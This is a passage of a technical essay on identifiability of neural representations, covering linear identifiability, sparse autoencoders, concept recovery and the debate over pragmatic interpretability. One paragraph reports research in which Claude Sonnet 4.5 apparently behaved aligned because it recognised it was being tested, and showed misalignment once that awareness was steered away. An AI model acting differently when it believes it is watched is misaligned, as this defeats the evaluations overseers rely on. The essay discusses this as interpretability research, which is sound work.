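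The best argument for this reading is that it requires much weaker assumptions about the world. The theorems about recovery assume that unobservable latent variables have particular distributions. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues has no latent variables. Its conditions concern two models' output probabilities and last-layer weights, so anyone with access to the models can check them, at least on a sample of inputs. However, the theorem establishes only statistical identifiability. It does not show whether models that agree have also found the truth, as the Platonic representation hypothesis (the idea that models are converging on a shared representation of reality) suggests.

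### From equal probabilities to a linear map

The models in question have two parts. An encoder f turns an input x into a representation of D numbers, and a function g assigns a vector of D numbers to each possible label y. The probability of a label is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidate labels. In an ordinary classifier, f is the whole network up to its last layer, and g(y) holds the last layer's weights for class y. In a language model such as GPT-2 or GPT-3, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or part of a word), and g(y) comes from a look-up table. The labels can also be complicated objects. Contrastive predictive coding, for example, trains a network to tell which patches come from the same image, so each label is itself a patch and g is a second network.

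Suppose that two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), both have representations of D numbers and give equal probabilities for every input and label. Choose any label y₀ as a reference. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves the log-odds of y against y₀:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x).

The other model has the same log-odds, so

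(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).

Each label gives one such linear equation. Take D labels besides the reference, and let the D differences g(y) − g(y₀) be the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding differences for g′ the columns of L′. The D equations then become Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the label vectors, so it is the same for every input, which is what linear identifiability means. If the representations f(x) of different inputs span the whole space, the label vectors satisfy g′(y) − g′(y₀) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ (g(y) − g(y₀)).

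The proof that ordinary classifiers recover the factors equated the network's log-odds with those of the assumed data-generating process. Here the proof equates the log-odds of two networks, so the data-generating process does not appear in the equation.

The *diversity condition* requires L and L′ to be invertible, and Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) discuss it at more length in the published version of their paper. The condition needs D independent differences, and therefore at least D + 1 labels. Language models meet this requirement easily because their vocabularies are large, and in contrastive learning the designer can generate as many patches as needed. Classifiers often fail it because they have too few classes. With ten classes, the condition can hold only if the representation has at most nine coordinates, and image networks commonly have hundreds. Roeder and colleagues therefore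 call it "an interesting curiosity" that their result covers supervised classification, and they recommend pretraining on a task with more varied labels.

Having enough labels does not guarantee that their vectors point in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues argue that this is a mild worry for neural networks, since label vectors drawn at random are almost never exactly linearly dependent. They can still be nearly dependent. If the differences between label vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), log-odds of 2 and 3 give the representation (2, 100), and raising the 3 to 3.01 changes it to (2, 101). The theorem still holds, but a tiny discrepancy between two models' outputs could produce a large one between their representations.

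The theorem assumes that the two models give equal probabilities, and training is not part of its statement. Trained models meet this assumption if both minimise the cross-entropy loss on unlimited data and can represent the true probabilities. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) point out in *All or None* that these models cannot represent the true probabilities of text exactly. Some sequences never occur, but the models give every sequence a nonzero probability because an exponential is never zero.

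### What the linear map preserves

A small example shows how much two models can differ while satisfying the theorem. Suppose models P and Q each have three labels and two coordinates. Model P has label differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model Q has (2, 0) and (1, 1). For some input, both models give the first two labels log-odds of 2 and 3 against the third, so the three probabilities are about 26%, 71% and 3.5%.

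In model P, the coordinates must satisfy p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 3, so the representation is (2, 3). In model Q, they must satisfy 2q₁ = 2 and q₁ + q₂ = 3, so it is (1, 2). Once each model's label vectors are fixed, these equations fully determine its representation. For all inputs, the same equations give the linear map q₁ = p₁/2 and q₂ = p₂ − p₁/2. Here are the results for this input and three others.

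| Input | Log-odds | Representation in P | Representation in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |
| b | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| c | 0, 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| d | 2, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

Any quantity that is a linear function of P is also a linear function of Q. Suppose that 3p₁ + p₂ tracks sentence length. Since p₁ = 2q₁ and p₂ = q₁ + q₂, the same quantity is 7q₁ + q₂ in Q, and both formulas give 9 for input a and 7 for input d. The map between P and Q also preserves parallel lines and midpoints.

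Individual coordinates are not preserved, since inputs b and d have the same second coordinate in Q but not in P. Distances also change. In P, the nearest neighbour of b is c, at a distance of 2, while d is 2.24 away. In Q, the nearest neighbour is d, at a distance of 1, while c is still 2 away. The angle between the vectors for c and d is 63 degrees in P and 90 degrees in Q. Researchers often cluster representations, search for nearest neighbours or compute cosine similarities, and all of these can give different answers in two models that make identical predictions.

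### Retrained networks and four sizes of GPT-2

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely finite training approaches this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear combinations of one set of measurements that correlate as strongly as possible with linear combinations of another. If one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other, the average correlation is 1.

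They designed their simulation to meet every assumption. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and divided them into 18 classes by direction. They then fitted a network to these classes and treated its predictions as the real labels, so that the model class contained the true probabilities. Two new networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, became almost perfectly linearly related after about 4,000 training steps.

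For a harder case, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the networks had to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same image. Agreement between pairs of networks increased as training progressed, and it was higher with more training data and with larger networks, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. One would expect this if networks were approaching the idealised case.

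They also compared four public versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Because noisy, unimportant directions can inflate the correlations, they first reduced each representation to its strongest directions, keeping between 16 and 768 of them. The models' last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers were. The theorem covers only the last layer, so this contrast supports it better than a high correlation alone would.

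The experiments use canonical correlation analysis, which finds whichever linear maps fit best, but the theorem predicts a particular map, determined by the label vectors. A high score therefore shows that the representations are linearly related, but not that the proof explains why. The theorem also applies only to models whose representations have equal width, but the four versions of GPT-2 have representations of different widths.

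Nelson and colleagues prove a result about earlier layers, for networks whose optimal versions all compute the same outputs. They assume that the later layers roughly preserve distances, stretching or shrinking small ones by a factor of at most 1 + L. Any two optimal versions then have the same earlier-layer representation up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most cΔ√(2L + L²), where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L and the error are both 0. At L = 0.01, the square root is about 0.14. Unlike linear identifiability, this result guarantees that the versions have the same distances and angles, up to that error. However, Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that its condition on the later layers is hard to test.

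### Models of different widths

Suppose a model R represents each input with three numbers and has label differences (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An input with log-odds of 2 and 3 must have the representation (2, 3, t), but t can be anything, such as the brightness of a picture or a random-looking function of the pixels. The probabilities would still equal those of P and Q. Another three-coordinate model could have the same outputs and a completely different t, so the two models' representations need not be linearly related.

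Marconato and colleagues give an example in which having one more token than there are coordinates is not enough to determine the representation. The three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences from the first vector are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which both lie along the second axis. Adding a cosine wave to the first coordinate of the representation therefore bends it without changing any probability.

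Their main theorem describes exactly what remains fixed in such cases. Let F be the span of the representations f(x), and G the span of the label differences. Projecting G onto F gives the part of the representation that affects the probabilities, which one might call its effective part. For model R, this is the plane of the first two coordinates. Likewise, projecting F onto G gives the effective part of the label vectors. Both effective parts have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the *effective complexity* of the model.

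They prove that two next-token predictors with a shared vocabulary, whatever their widths, give the same probabilities if and only if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate the effective parts of their representations and of their label vectors. These maps must preserve the dot products between the representations' effective parts and those of the label vectors. Anything outside the effective parts can differ between the models. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues is the special case in which the widths are equal and the effective part of the representation is the whole space.

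A model's effective complexity is a property of the probabilities it outputs, so anyone could compute it without inspecting the model's internals. It equals the rank (the number of linearly independent columns) of a table of log-odds with a row for each text and a column for each token, which is 2 for P, Q and R. A wide model can therefore match a narrow one's probabilities exactly only if the wide model's effective complexity is no greater than the narrow model's width.

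In principle, this resolves the problem of differing widths in the GPT-2 experiment. However, the larger versions of GPT-2 predict text better than the smaller ones, so they assign different probabilities, and neither theorem strictly applies to them.

### Properties that all equivalent models share, or none

Researchers have found many linear patterns in language models. In a well-known example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues asked whether a linear pattern found in one model must also appear in every model with the same output probabilities.

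For parallel vectors, the answer follows from a translation into probabilities. They prove that the two difference vectors are parallel, within the effective part of the label vectors, if and only if there is a nonzero constant β such that

log [p("easy" | s) / p("easiest" | s)] = β log [p("lucky" | s) / p("luckiest" | s)]

for every text s. The equation contains nothing but probabilities, so two models with equal probabilities must either both satisfy it or both violate it. Outside the effective part, the vectors may point in any direction, and parallelism in one model implies nothing about another.

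A more elaborate pattern concerns questions put to the model. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a query q, such as "What is the written language?". A model *linearly represents* the query if the representation of the text followed by the query is a linear function of the representation of the text alone, plus a constant:

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b for every text s.

This needs to hold only for the directions that matter for the chosen replies, such as the names of languages. Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has this property and the directions involved lie within the effective parts, every model with the same probabilities has it too, which is what "all or none" in their title means.

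The same result covers linear probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's representations to find out what information they contain. Suppose a model linearly represents the query "Is the text written in English?". Then a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if someone appended the question, and every equivalent model also has such a probe. In this definition, the probe's target is the model's own answer, not the actual language of the text, so if the model mistakes Dutch for English, a perfect probe will too.

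These proofs don't depend on meaning. Marconato and colleagues note that the differences between random strings of characters could be parallel in the same way. The proofs also don't show that linear patterns will occur, since the theorem allows either all equivalent models or none of them to have a given pattern. They explain why a pattern in one model should also appear in equivalent models, but other theories are needed to explain how it arises.

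In one respect, real models agree more than the theorem requires. Researchers often show parallel vectors by plotting a representation along its directions of greatest variance. Large distortions outside the effective parts would dominate such a plot and hide the parallel vectors, yet the vectors often look parallel. Marconato and colleagues infer that these distortions are small in practice. They suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in such models, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others. If the latter is right, identifiability theory does not yet explain part of the observed agreement.

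### When supervised training fixes a representation

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, considers predictors of the form c(h(x)), where h is an encoder and c is a head. The *fiber* of a predictor is the set of permitted pairs (h, c) that make the same predictions as it does, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The criterion is that the predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

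This is close to a restatement of what it means to determine something, and the proof is correspondingly short. It is useful because it forces anyone who makes a claim about a representation to specify which pairs are permitted. If all pairs are, very few properties pass. One can append any extra information q(x) to the representation and extend the head so that it gives the new coordinate no weight:

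h_new(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c_new(u, v) = c(u).

The predictions stay the same, but a compressed representation may no longer be compressed, and one that didn't change when an image was mirrored may now change. Sevetlidis demonstrated this on OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects in several visual styles, called domains. After he appended the domain label to the representation, a probe's accuracy in identifying the domain rose from 66.7% to 100%, while every prediction about the object stayed the same. Appending the label guaranteed this result, so it illustrates the point but isn't evidence about how networks usually train.

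This construction does not contradict the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, because the theorem's diversity condition excludes it. The head gives the new coordinate zero weight, so the label differences are all zero in that coordinate and cannot span the enlarged space. Among pairs of a fixed width that satisfy the condition, any two in the same fiber are related by an invertible linear transformation. For these pairs, supervised training to the optimum fixes exactly the properties that no such transformation can change.

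Invariance is one of them. Sevetlidis shows that if the head maps different representations to different predictions, a transformation of the input leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the predictions unchanged. The diversity condition guarantees such a head, since the log-odds determine f(x). One could therefore test whether the representation of a model that meets this condition changes when an image is mirrored by comparing the model's output probabilities for images and their mirror images.

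Matching the top-ranked labels alone would not be enough, since log-odds of 2 and 3 give the same top label as log-odds of 1 and 4. Equal accuracy is weaker still, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. Sevetlidis makes the general point that the loss, a single number, carries less information than the predictions, which carry less than the encoder and head.

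His experiment on Waterbirds shows how much representations can differ between networks that perform similarly. The images show birds against land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. He trained networks by several methods, with ten random seeds for each, and selected versions with similar accuracy and loss. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 87.7% and a representation with an effective rank of 35.7, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. A method that penalises excess information gave an accuracy of 88.8% and an effective rank of 1.8. The effective rank also varied greatly between seeds within ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 18.9.

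The results of Marconato and colleagues suggest why a task like this constrains the representation so little. Two classes have only one log-odds between them, so the effective complexity is at most 1. Even if two models gave exactly the same probabilities, this would fix only one direction of the representation and leave the rest free. A language model must give probabilities for a large vocabulary, which can constrain many more directions.

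### Moving an analysis from one model to another

Where the conditions hold, an analysis of one trained model also applies to its retrained copies, as long as the result does not change under invertible linear maps. For example, if a linear probe can recover sentence length from one model's representation, a linear probe could also recover it from a retrained copy's. Roeder and colleagues hope that researchers could in principle train such a model once, instead of retraining it to check their results. They also warn that a model may reproducibly learn the biases of its dataset, and that people may mistake this consistency for objectivity.

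A probe can also transfer between models without new training labels. If f′(x) = A f(x) and a probe on the original model computes w·f(x), then the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹ w give the same value on the other model. One can calculate A from the two sets of label vectors, or run the same inputs through both models and fit a linear map. If the two models' outputs were exactly equal, D inputs with linearly independent representations would be enough for the fit. Real models would need more, and testing the map on further inputs would show how well it works.

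Researchers sometimes *steer* a model by adding a vector v to its representation to make some outputs more likely. Steering vectors follow a different rule from probes, and the equivalent of v in the other model is A v, not (Aᵀ)⁻¹ v. In model P, using (1, 0) as a probe gives the first log-odds, and adding the same vector to the representation raises that log-odds by 1 without changing the other. In model Q, the corresponding probe is (2, 0), but the corresponding steering vector is (½, −½). The probe and steering vector are the same in P only because of its coordinates, so someone who converted the probe to Q and then steered with it would change both log-odds.

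## The third reading: learned features have a fixed meaning

Anyone who knows the linear map between two models can use it to convert a probe or a steering vector from one to the other, but not the label of a single coordinate, because that coordinate may have no counterpart in the other model. Yet many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, want such labels. They want to establish, for example, that feature 7 means speech, and then monitor or control the network by watching or adjusting that feature.

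Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It starts from a network's activations, the vector x of N numbers that the network computes at some layer, and rewrites them as a longer code z of K numbers:

z = f(x),  x̂ = Dz + b.

The K columns of D, called atoms, form a dictionary of directions in the space of activations. A small SAE might have 4,096 atoms for 768 activations and allow only 40 entries of z to be nonzero for each input. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as it can. Researchers then look at the inputs for which an entry of z is large and name the entry after what those inputs have in common.

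*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a name needs an identifiability result to support it.

### The remixing argument

Without any sparsity, an autoencoder with encoder r and decoder q has a loss equal to the squared distance between x and q(r(x)). Replacing the encoder with a⁻¹∘r and the decoder with q∘a, for any invertible function a, leaves every reconstruction and therefore the loss unchanged, because a and a⁻¹ cancel. If the model class permits the new encoder and decoder, the loss gives no basis for choosing the old pair over the new one.

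Suppose the inputs are recordings, and one autoencoder's code gives the loudness of speech and the loudness of music, (s, m). A second autoencoder has the code (s + m, s − m). Its decoder can recover s and m from the sum and the difference, so it reconstructs the recordings just as well. A recording with speech at 2 and no music has the code (2, 0) in the first autoencoder and (2, 2) in the second. With music at 2 and no speech, the codes are (0, 2) and (2, −2). The second autoencoder's first coordinate therefore responds equally to speech and to music. So "coordinate 1 means speech" is true only of the first autoencoder, even though both are equally good solutions.

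Now suppose that every optimal solution has a coordinate that tracks speech alone, though its position and scale may vary. The label then applies to that coordinate in every solution. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues take this invariance across the equivalence class to be what fixes a coordinate's meaning.

Proponents of the third reading treat "ground-truth" variables as reference points for stating which distinctions a given kind of evidence can recover, so they need not believe that true factors exist. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, but someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, the data and interventions available to researchers limit which features they can distinguish. The third reading's assumptions about the world are therefore close to the second's, but it needs a stronger guarantee than linear identifiability.

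A label may still be accurate for a single autoencoder. Feature 7 of one SAE may reliably respond to speech, and someone who uses only that SAE can rely on it. The remixing argument is consistent with this, but it undermines the stronger claim that the network's activations divide into speech and music rather than some other pair of quantities.

Researchers often word their findings loosely enough to suggest the stronger claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. They rated the strength of each claim partly by its verbs, such as "encodes", so the figure measures loose wording. They don't take it to mean that the findings are unreliable.

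### What sparsity rules out

Requiring sparsity rules out some of these remixings. If each recording contains either speech or music but never both, the code (s, m) has one nonzero entry, while (s + m, s − m) has two. An autoencoder limited to one nonzero entry per recording cannot use the second code.

Sparsity no longer helps if every recording contains both speech and music. Each code then nearly always has two nonzero entries, so limiting the number of nonzero entries does not favour either code. If speech and music also occur in a constant proportion, a single atom for the mixture can replace the two separate ones, and sparsity then favours a feature that merges them.

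Large dictionaries bring a further ambiguity. Suppose there are two activations and three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The input (3, 1) equals both 3d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁ + √2 d₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two atoms. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore represent the same input differently, one with feature 2 present and the other with feature 3.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses every atom has an alternative that reconstructs equally accurately but, with positive probability, picks different atoms for an input. Finding that retrained SAEs have similar dictionaries is therefore not enough to show that they describe a given input in the same way.

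### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The same paper gives conditions that rule out such alternatives. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if any two copies, trained on unlimited data, have approximately the same dictionary and the same codes once the order and signs of their atoms are matched. This is a form of statistical near-identifiability.

The main condition comes from compressed sensing, a field that studies how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. The dictionary must roughly preserve the length of a sparse code:

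(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

In effect, atoms that occur together must be nearly perpendicular. Suppose two codes, z and z′, both reconstruct x to within a distance e. Then Dz and Dz′ are at most 2e apart. If the condition covers the difference z − z′ and δ is below 1, the codes are at most 2e/√(1 − δ) apart, so they are equal if reconstruction is perfect. In the example with three atoms, the codes (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, √2) differ by (1, 1, −√2). The dictionary maps this difference to zero, which violates the condition.

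Checking the condition for every possible set of atoms is infeasible because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore require it only for the atoms that appear in two codes drawn independently from the data. Researchers can estimate how well a trained SAE satisfies this weaker condition.

Because the dictionary is also unknown, the theorem needs two assumptions about how the codes vary. The first is that, for any two atoms A and B, two independent inputs sometimes share only A, and sometimes share no atoms while one uses A and the other uses B. If the atoms for speech and music always appeared together, only the plane they span could be recovered from the data. The second assumption is that, for each set of active atoms, the coefficients fill out a region rather than, for example, all lying on a line.

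Under these conditions, two SAEs that reconstruct almost every input with a squared error of at most ε have the same dictionary and codes up to order, sign and a bounded discrepancy that shrinks to zero as ε does. Real SAEs have errors well above zero, and in the paper's tests on language-model activations, copies trained from different seeds agreed only partly.

Other theorems assume that true features exist and give conditions under which an SAE finds them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the solution is unique and correct in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input and an unknown total number of features, but it requires nearly perpendicular features and at least as many data points as features.

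Near-perpendicularity is a strong assumption for language models, because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are related, and a model may well represent them in directions that are not nearly perpendicular.

### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and avoids the requirement by working with differences between texts. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three change. Nobody has to label the changes or know how many there are.

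They assume the linear representation hypothesis, which in their version states that a text with concept values c has the representation z = Ac for some fixed matrix A. There may be far more concepts than coordinates of z, and then c can't be recovered from z. But if c changes by δ, the representation changes by Aδ, which doesn't depend on the concepts that stay the same. So the only columns of A that matter are those for concepts that vary somewhere in the dataset, and the theory requires these columns to be linearly independent. This means that at most as many concepts can vary as z has coordinates, typically a thousand or more in language models.

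A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes each difference as a vector with one entry per varying concept, then decodes that vector, using only linear maps and constant shifts. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero entries.

Without the sparsity limit, the result is linear identifiability. If the changes in the data point in enough directions, perfect reconstruction forces the decoder's columns to span the same space as the relevant columns of A, so the learned changes are an invertible linear transformation of the real ones. Adding the sparsity limit removes the mixing. Suppose a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third change only topic and a third change both. Coordinates for sentiment and topic have (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 nonzero entries per pair on average, while coordinates for their sum and difference have 2. If the limit equals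 the true average, only the unmixed coordinates satisfy it.

The general theorem requires that, for any two varying concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other alone. It also requires that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. The example shows why the second condition is needed. If sentiment and topic always changed by equal amounts when they changed together, one could use one coordinate for the joint change and another for sentiment alone. Pairs that change only topic would then need two nonzero entries, but pairs that change both would need only one, so the average would again be 4/3. Continuous variation rules out this tie. The proof shows that, under both conditions, every linear remixing raises the expected number of nonzero entries unless it only reorders and rescales the coordinates.

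The theorem still holds when concepts are correlated, or when all the concepts but one change in a pair. It fails if sentiment and topic *always* change together. The correct coordinates then need two entries for every pair, but so do the sum and the difference, so the limit excludes nothing. The learned features need not correspond to sentiment or topic separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use this case to illustrate their point that a feature's meaning cannot be finer than the variation in the data.

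When the theorem applies, each column of the decoder is a steering vector for one concept. Adding it to a representation has the same effect as changing that concept by some amount. A researcher could add each column in turn, read the text the model generates, and then name the concept.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on representations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They measured the correlation between learned features and known concepts, where 1 means perfect recovery. The comparison included GemmaScope (a set of large pre-trained SAEs) and a linear probe that had access to the labels.

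| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The theorem gives reason to expect the SSAE's large advantage on correlated concepts. The advantage is smaller on natural text and nearly zero for refusal. An SSAE vector for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. On those words, vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

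In these experiments, better recovery of individual concepts usually went with better steering, but not always. When the SSAE had more entries than there were varying concepts, the correlation scores dropped substantially but steering became more accurate.

### Next-token prediction and concepts

The SSAE theorem assumes that language models represent concepts linearly. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive something similar from the training objective. It assumes that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic, language and sentiment, underlies each text x and its next token y. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, but x and y must be independent given c. The text need not determine the concepts with certainty.

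The theorem concerns the posterior p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts given the text. By Bayes' rule, for every c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side doesn't depend on c, so one can average the right side over c with any weights. Liu and colleagues use p(c | y). Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ gives

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + constant − correction,

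where the constant does not depend on the text and the correction collects the terms in log p(c | x, y). A perfectly trained model has the same log-odds, and in the model they equal (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x), as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. With enough tokens to satisfy the diversity condition, one can solve for the representation:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the square brackets stand for the list of log-posteriors of all combinations. The representation is thus approximately a linear function of how strongly the text supports each combination of concepts.

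If two texts differ in only one binary concept, and each text almost determines its concepts, their representations differ along a direction that belongs to that concept. This would explain why the vector from "woman" to "man" roughly matches the one from "queen" to "king", why linear probes can detect concepts, and why adding a concept's direction steers the output. All three patterns would come from the same matrix A.

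However, the theorem does not give full recovery. Twenty binary concepts have over a million combinations, far more than a representation has coordinates, so A generally has no inverse. The posteriors determine the representation but cannot all be recovered from it. The proof also does not show that people would recognise the concepts. c must include everything in the text that bears on the next token, including details of grammar and wording as well as topic and sentiment.

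The approximation also depends on delicate conditions, including that log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀) differ by at most a small number δ. If this held for every combination c, Bayes' rule would imply that the log-odds of tokens y and y₀ differ by at most 2δ between any two texts. For small δ, the text would barely affect the relative probability of the two tokens, leaving the representation almost nothing to encode. Liu and colleagues say they mean only the relevant combinations, which would avoid the problem, but their formula does not include this restriction.

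They tested a consequence of the theorem on several families of language models, using word pairs for 27 binary concepts. For each concept, they computed the average direction between the paired words and trained a linear classifier on the same words. As predicted, each classifier aligned closely with its own concept's direction and much less with the other 26 directions. This is a weak test, because a classifier that separates two groups of words tends to point from one group to the other whether or not the theorem is true.

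The theorem suggests a way to evaluate SAEs. A feature that stands for one concept should track only that concept's log-posterior, which a probe trained on labelled pairs can estimate. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE and, for each concept, picked the feature that best matched the probe. Even for these best matches, the average correlations were all below 0.8. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) builds on the theorem to extract concepts directly by looking for a linear transformation that undoes the mixing.

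### Different tasks, different guarantees

Since a leftover change can be harmless for one use of a representation and not for another, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose matching the guarantee to the task:

- *Binary classification* needs identifiability only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift), which a linear classifier can absorb.
- *Steering* needs blockwise identifiability. Several coordinates may jointly carry a concept, and it doesn't matter how they mix with each other if they do not mix with the coordinates for other concepts.
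- *Knowledge editing*, which changes a single fact in a model, needs elementwise identifiability. If one coordinate carries parts of two facts, an edit to one fact will disturb the other.

The proposal describes elementwise identifiability as the strongest guarantee, one that includes the other two. This is true for theorems that leave only the order and scale of coordinates undetermined, such as the SSAE theorem, but not for those that also allow nonlinear changes to each coordinate.

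The guarantee needed for steering also depends on whether the researcher has labels. With labelled pairs of texts that differ in one concept, the researcher can use the difference between their representations as a steering vector, and a linear guarantee is enough to convert it for a retrained model. Without labels, the researcher has to take the vector from the learned coordinates, and Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues show that a linear guarantee is then insufficient. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list the weakest guarantee that suffices in practice as an open question.

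### The pragmatic objection

Some interpretability researchers doubt that uniqueness is worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They recommend judging a method by its success on a *proxy task*, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. A proxy is good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress toward that goal.

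Their leading example comes from Anthropic. In a set of safety tests, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The vector was useful even though no theorem showed that it was unique.

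The team's experience with SAEs suggests the same conclusion. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and mostly measured how well sparse codes reconstructed activations, but later found it unclear what a better score implied. They learned much more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers. This prediction was mostly false.

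Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion tacitly relies on identifiability. Success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if we can rule out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, if the vector subtracted from Claude also carried some of the model's general caution, the rate of misalignment would rise for a reason that has little to do with tests. They think such alternatives are common, citing edits that fail when someone rephrases the question and steering vectors that misfire on new kinds of prompt. In their view, the disappointing SAE classifiers failed because the training data did not determine which features would generalise.

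The reply is right that generalising from success on a proxy requires an argument, but that argument need not be a theorem. In the Claude example, one could check whether the vector changes the model's behaviour on requests that call for caution but look nothing like tests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that extensive testing of this kind partly addresses the problem, and they have not yet shown that their framework can predict failures.

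Uniqueness also does not guarantee success on unfamiliar data. If a classifier and every retrained copy of it relied on the water behind a waterbird, the feature would be perfectly reproducible but would still fail on a photograph of a duck in a field. The diagnosis of the SAE classifiers is therefore only one possible explanation.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review, broadly supports the pragmatic approach but points out that it offers no way to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Identifiability theory can help because its conditions indicate where to look for such failures. For example, if a sentiment feature was learned from pairs of texts, a researcher would check whether any pairs differed in sentiment but not in topic. If none did, the feature might mix the two, and a test in which they also vary together could still succeed. The researcher would then need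 a test that varies sentiment and topic separately.

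## Can the assumptions about the world be tested?

People can check by reading whether two texts differ in sentiment but not in topic. The theorems about recovering the factors behind data need similar assumptions about quantities that nobody has observed, for example that an intervention changed only one hidden variable. The main dispute over the first reading is whether anyone could know that such assumptions hold for a real dataset.

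### What a good fit leaves open

As in the remixing argument, replacing the factors z with T(z), for any invertible function T, leaves the data unchanged if the mixing function is adjusted to undo T. If this alternative also meets the theorem's assumptions, T must be a permitted change, such as a reordering. The theorem does not apply to alternatives that violate its assumptions, and no amount of data can rule them out.

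In the house example, the sensor readings might really come from the outdoor temperature and the room temperature, which are not independent. The iVAE theorem does not cover such a process, but iVAE could still fit the readings perfectly with the outdoor temperature and the effect of the occupants as its factors.

A bad fit is more informative, because some assumptions constrain the observed data. Take an iVAE process with no noise and two factors, each with a single function T_i. For any two conditions, the log ratio of their densities is a weighted sum of T₁(z₁) and T₂(z₂), plus a constant. Three conditions provide two such log ratios, which is enough for the theorem. A fourth condition provides another, which must be a weighted sum of the first two, plus a constant. If it is not, no such process produced the data. But if the data pass this test, they also pass it for every alternative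 T(z), since the alternatives produce the same densities.

### Image crops and the contrastive theorem

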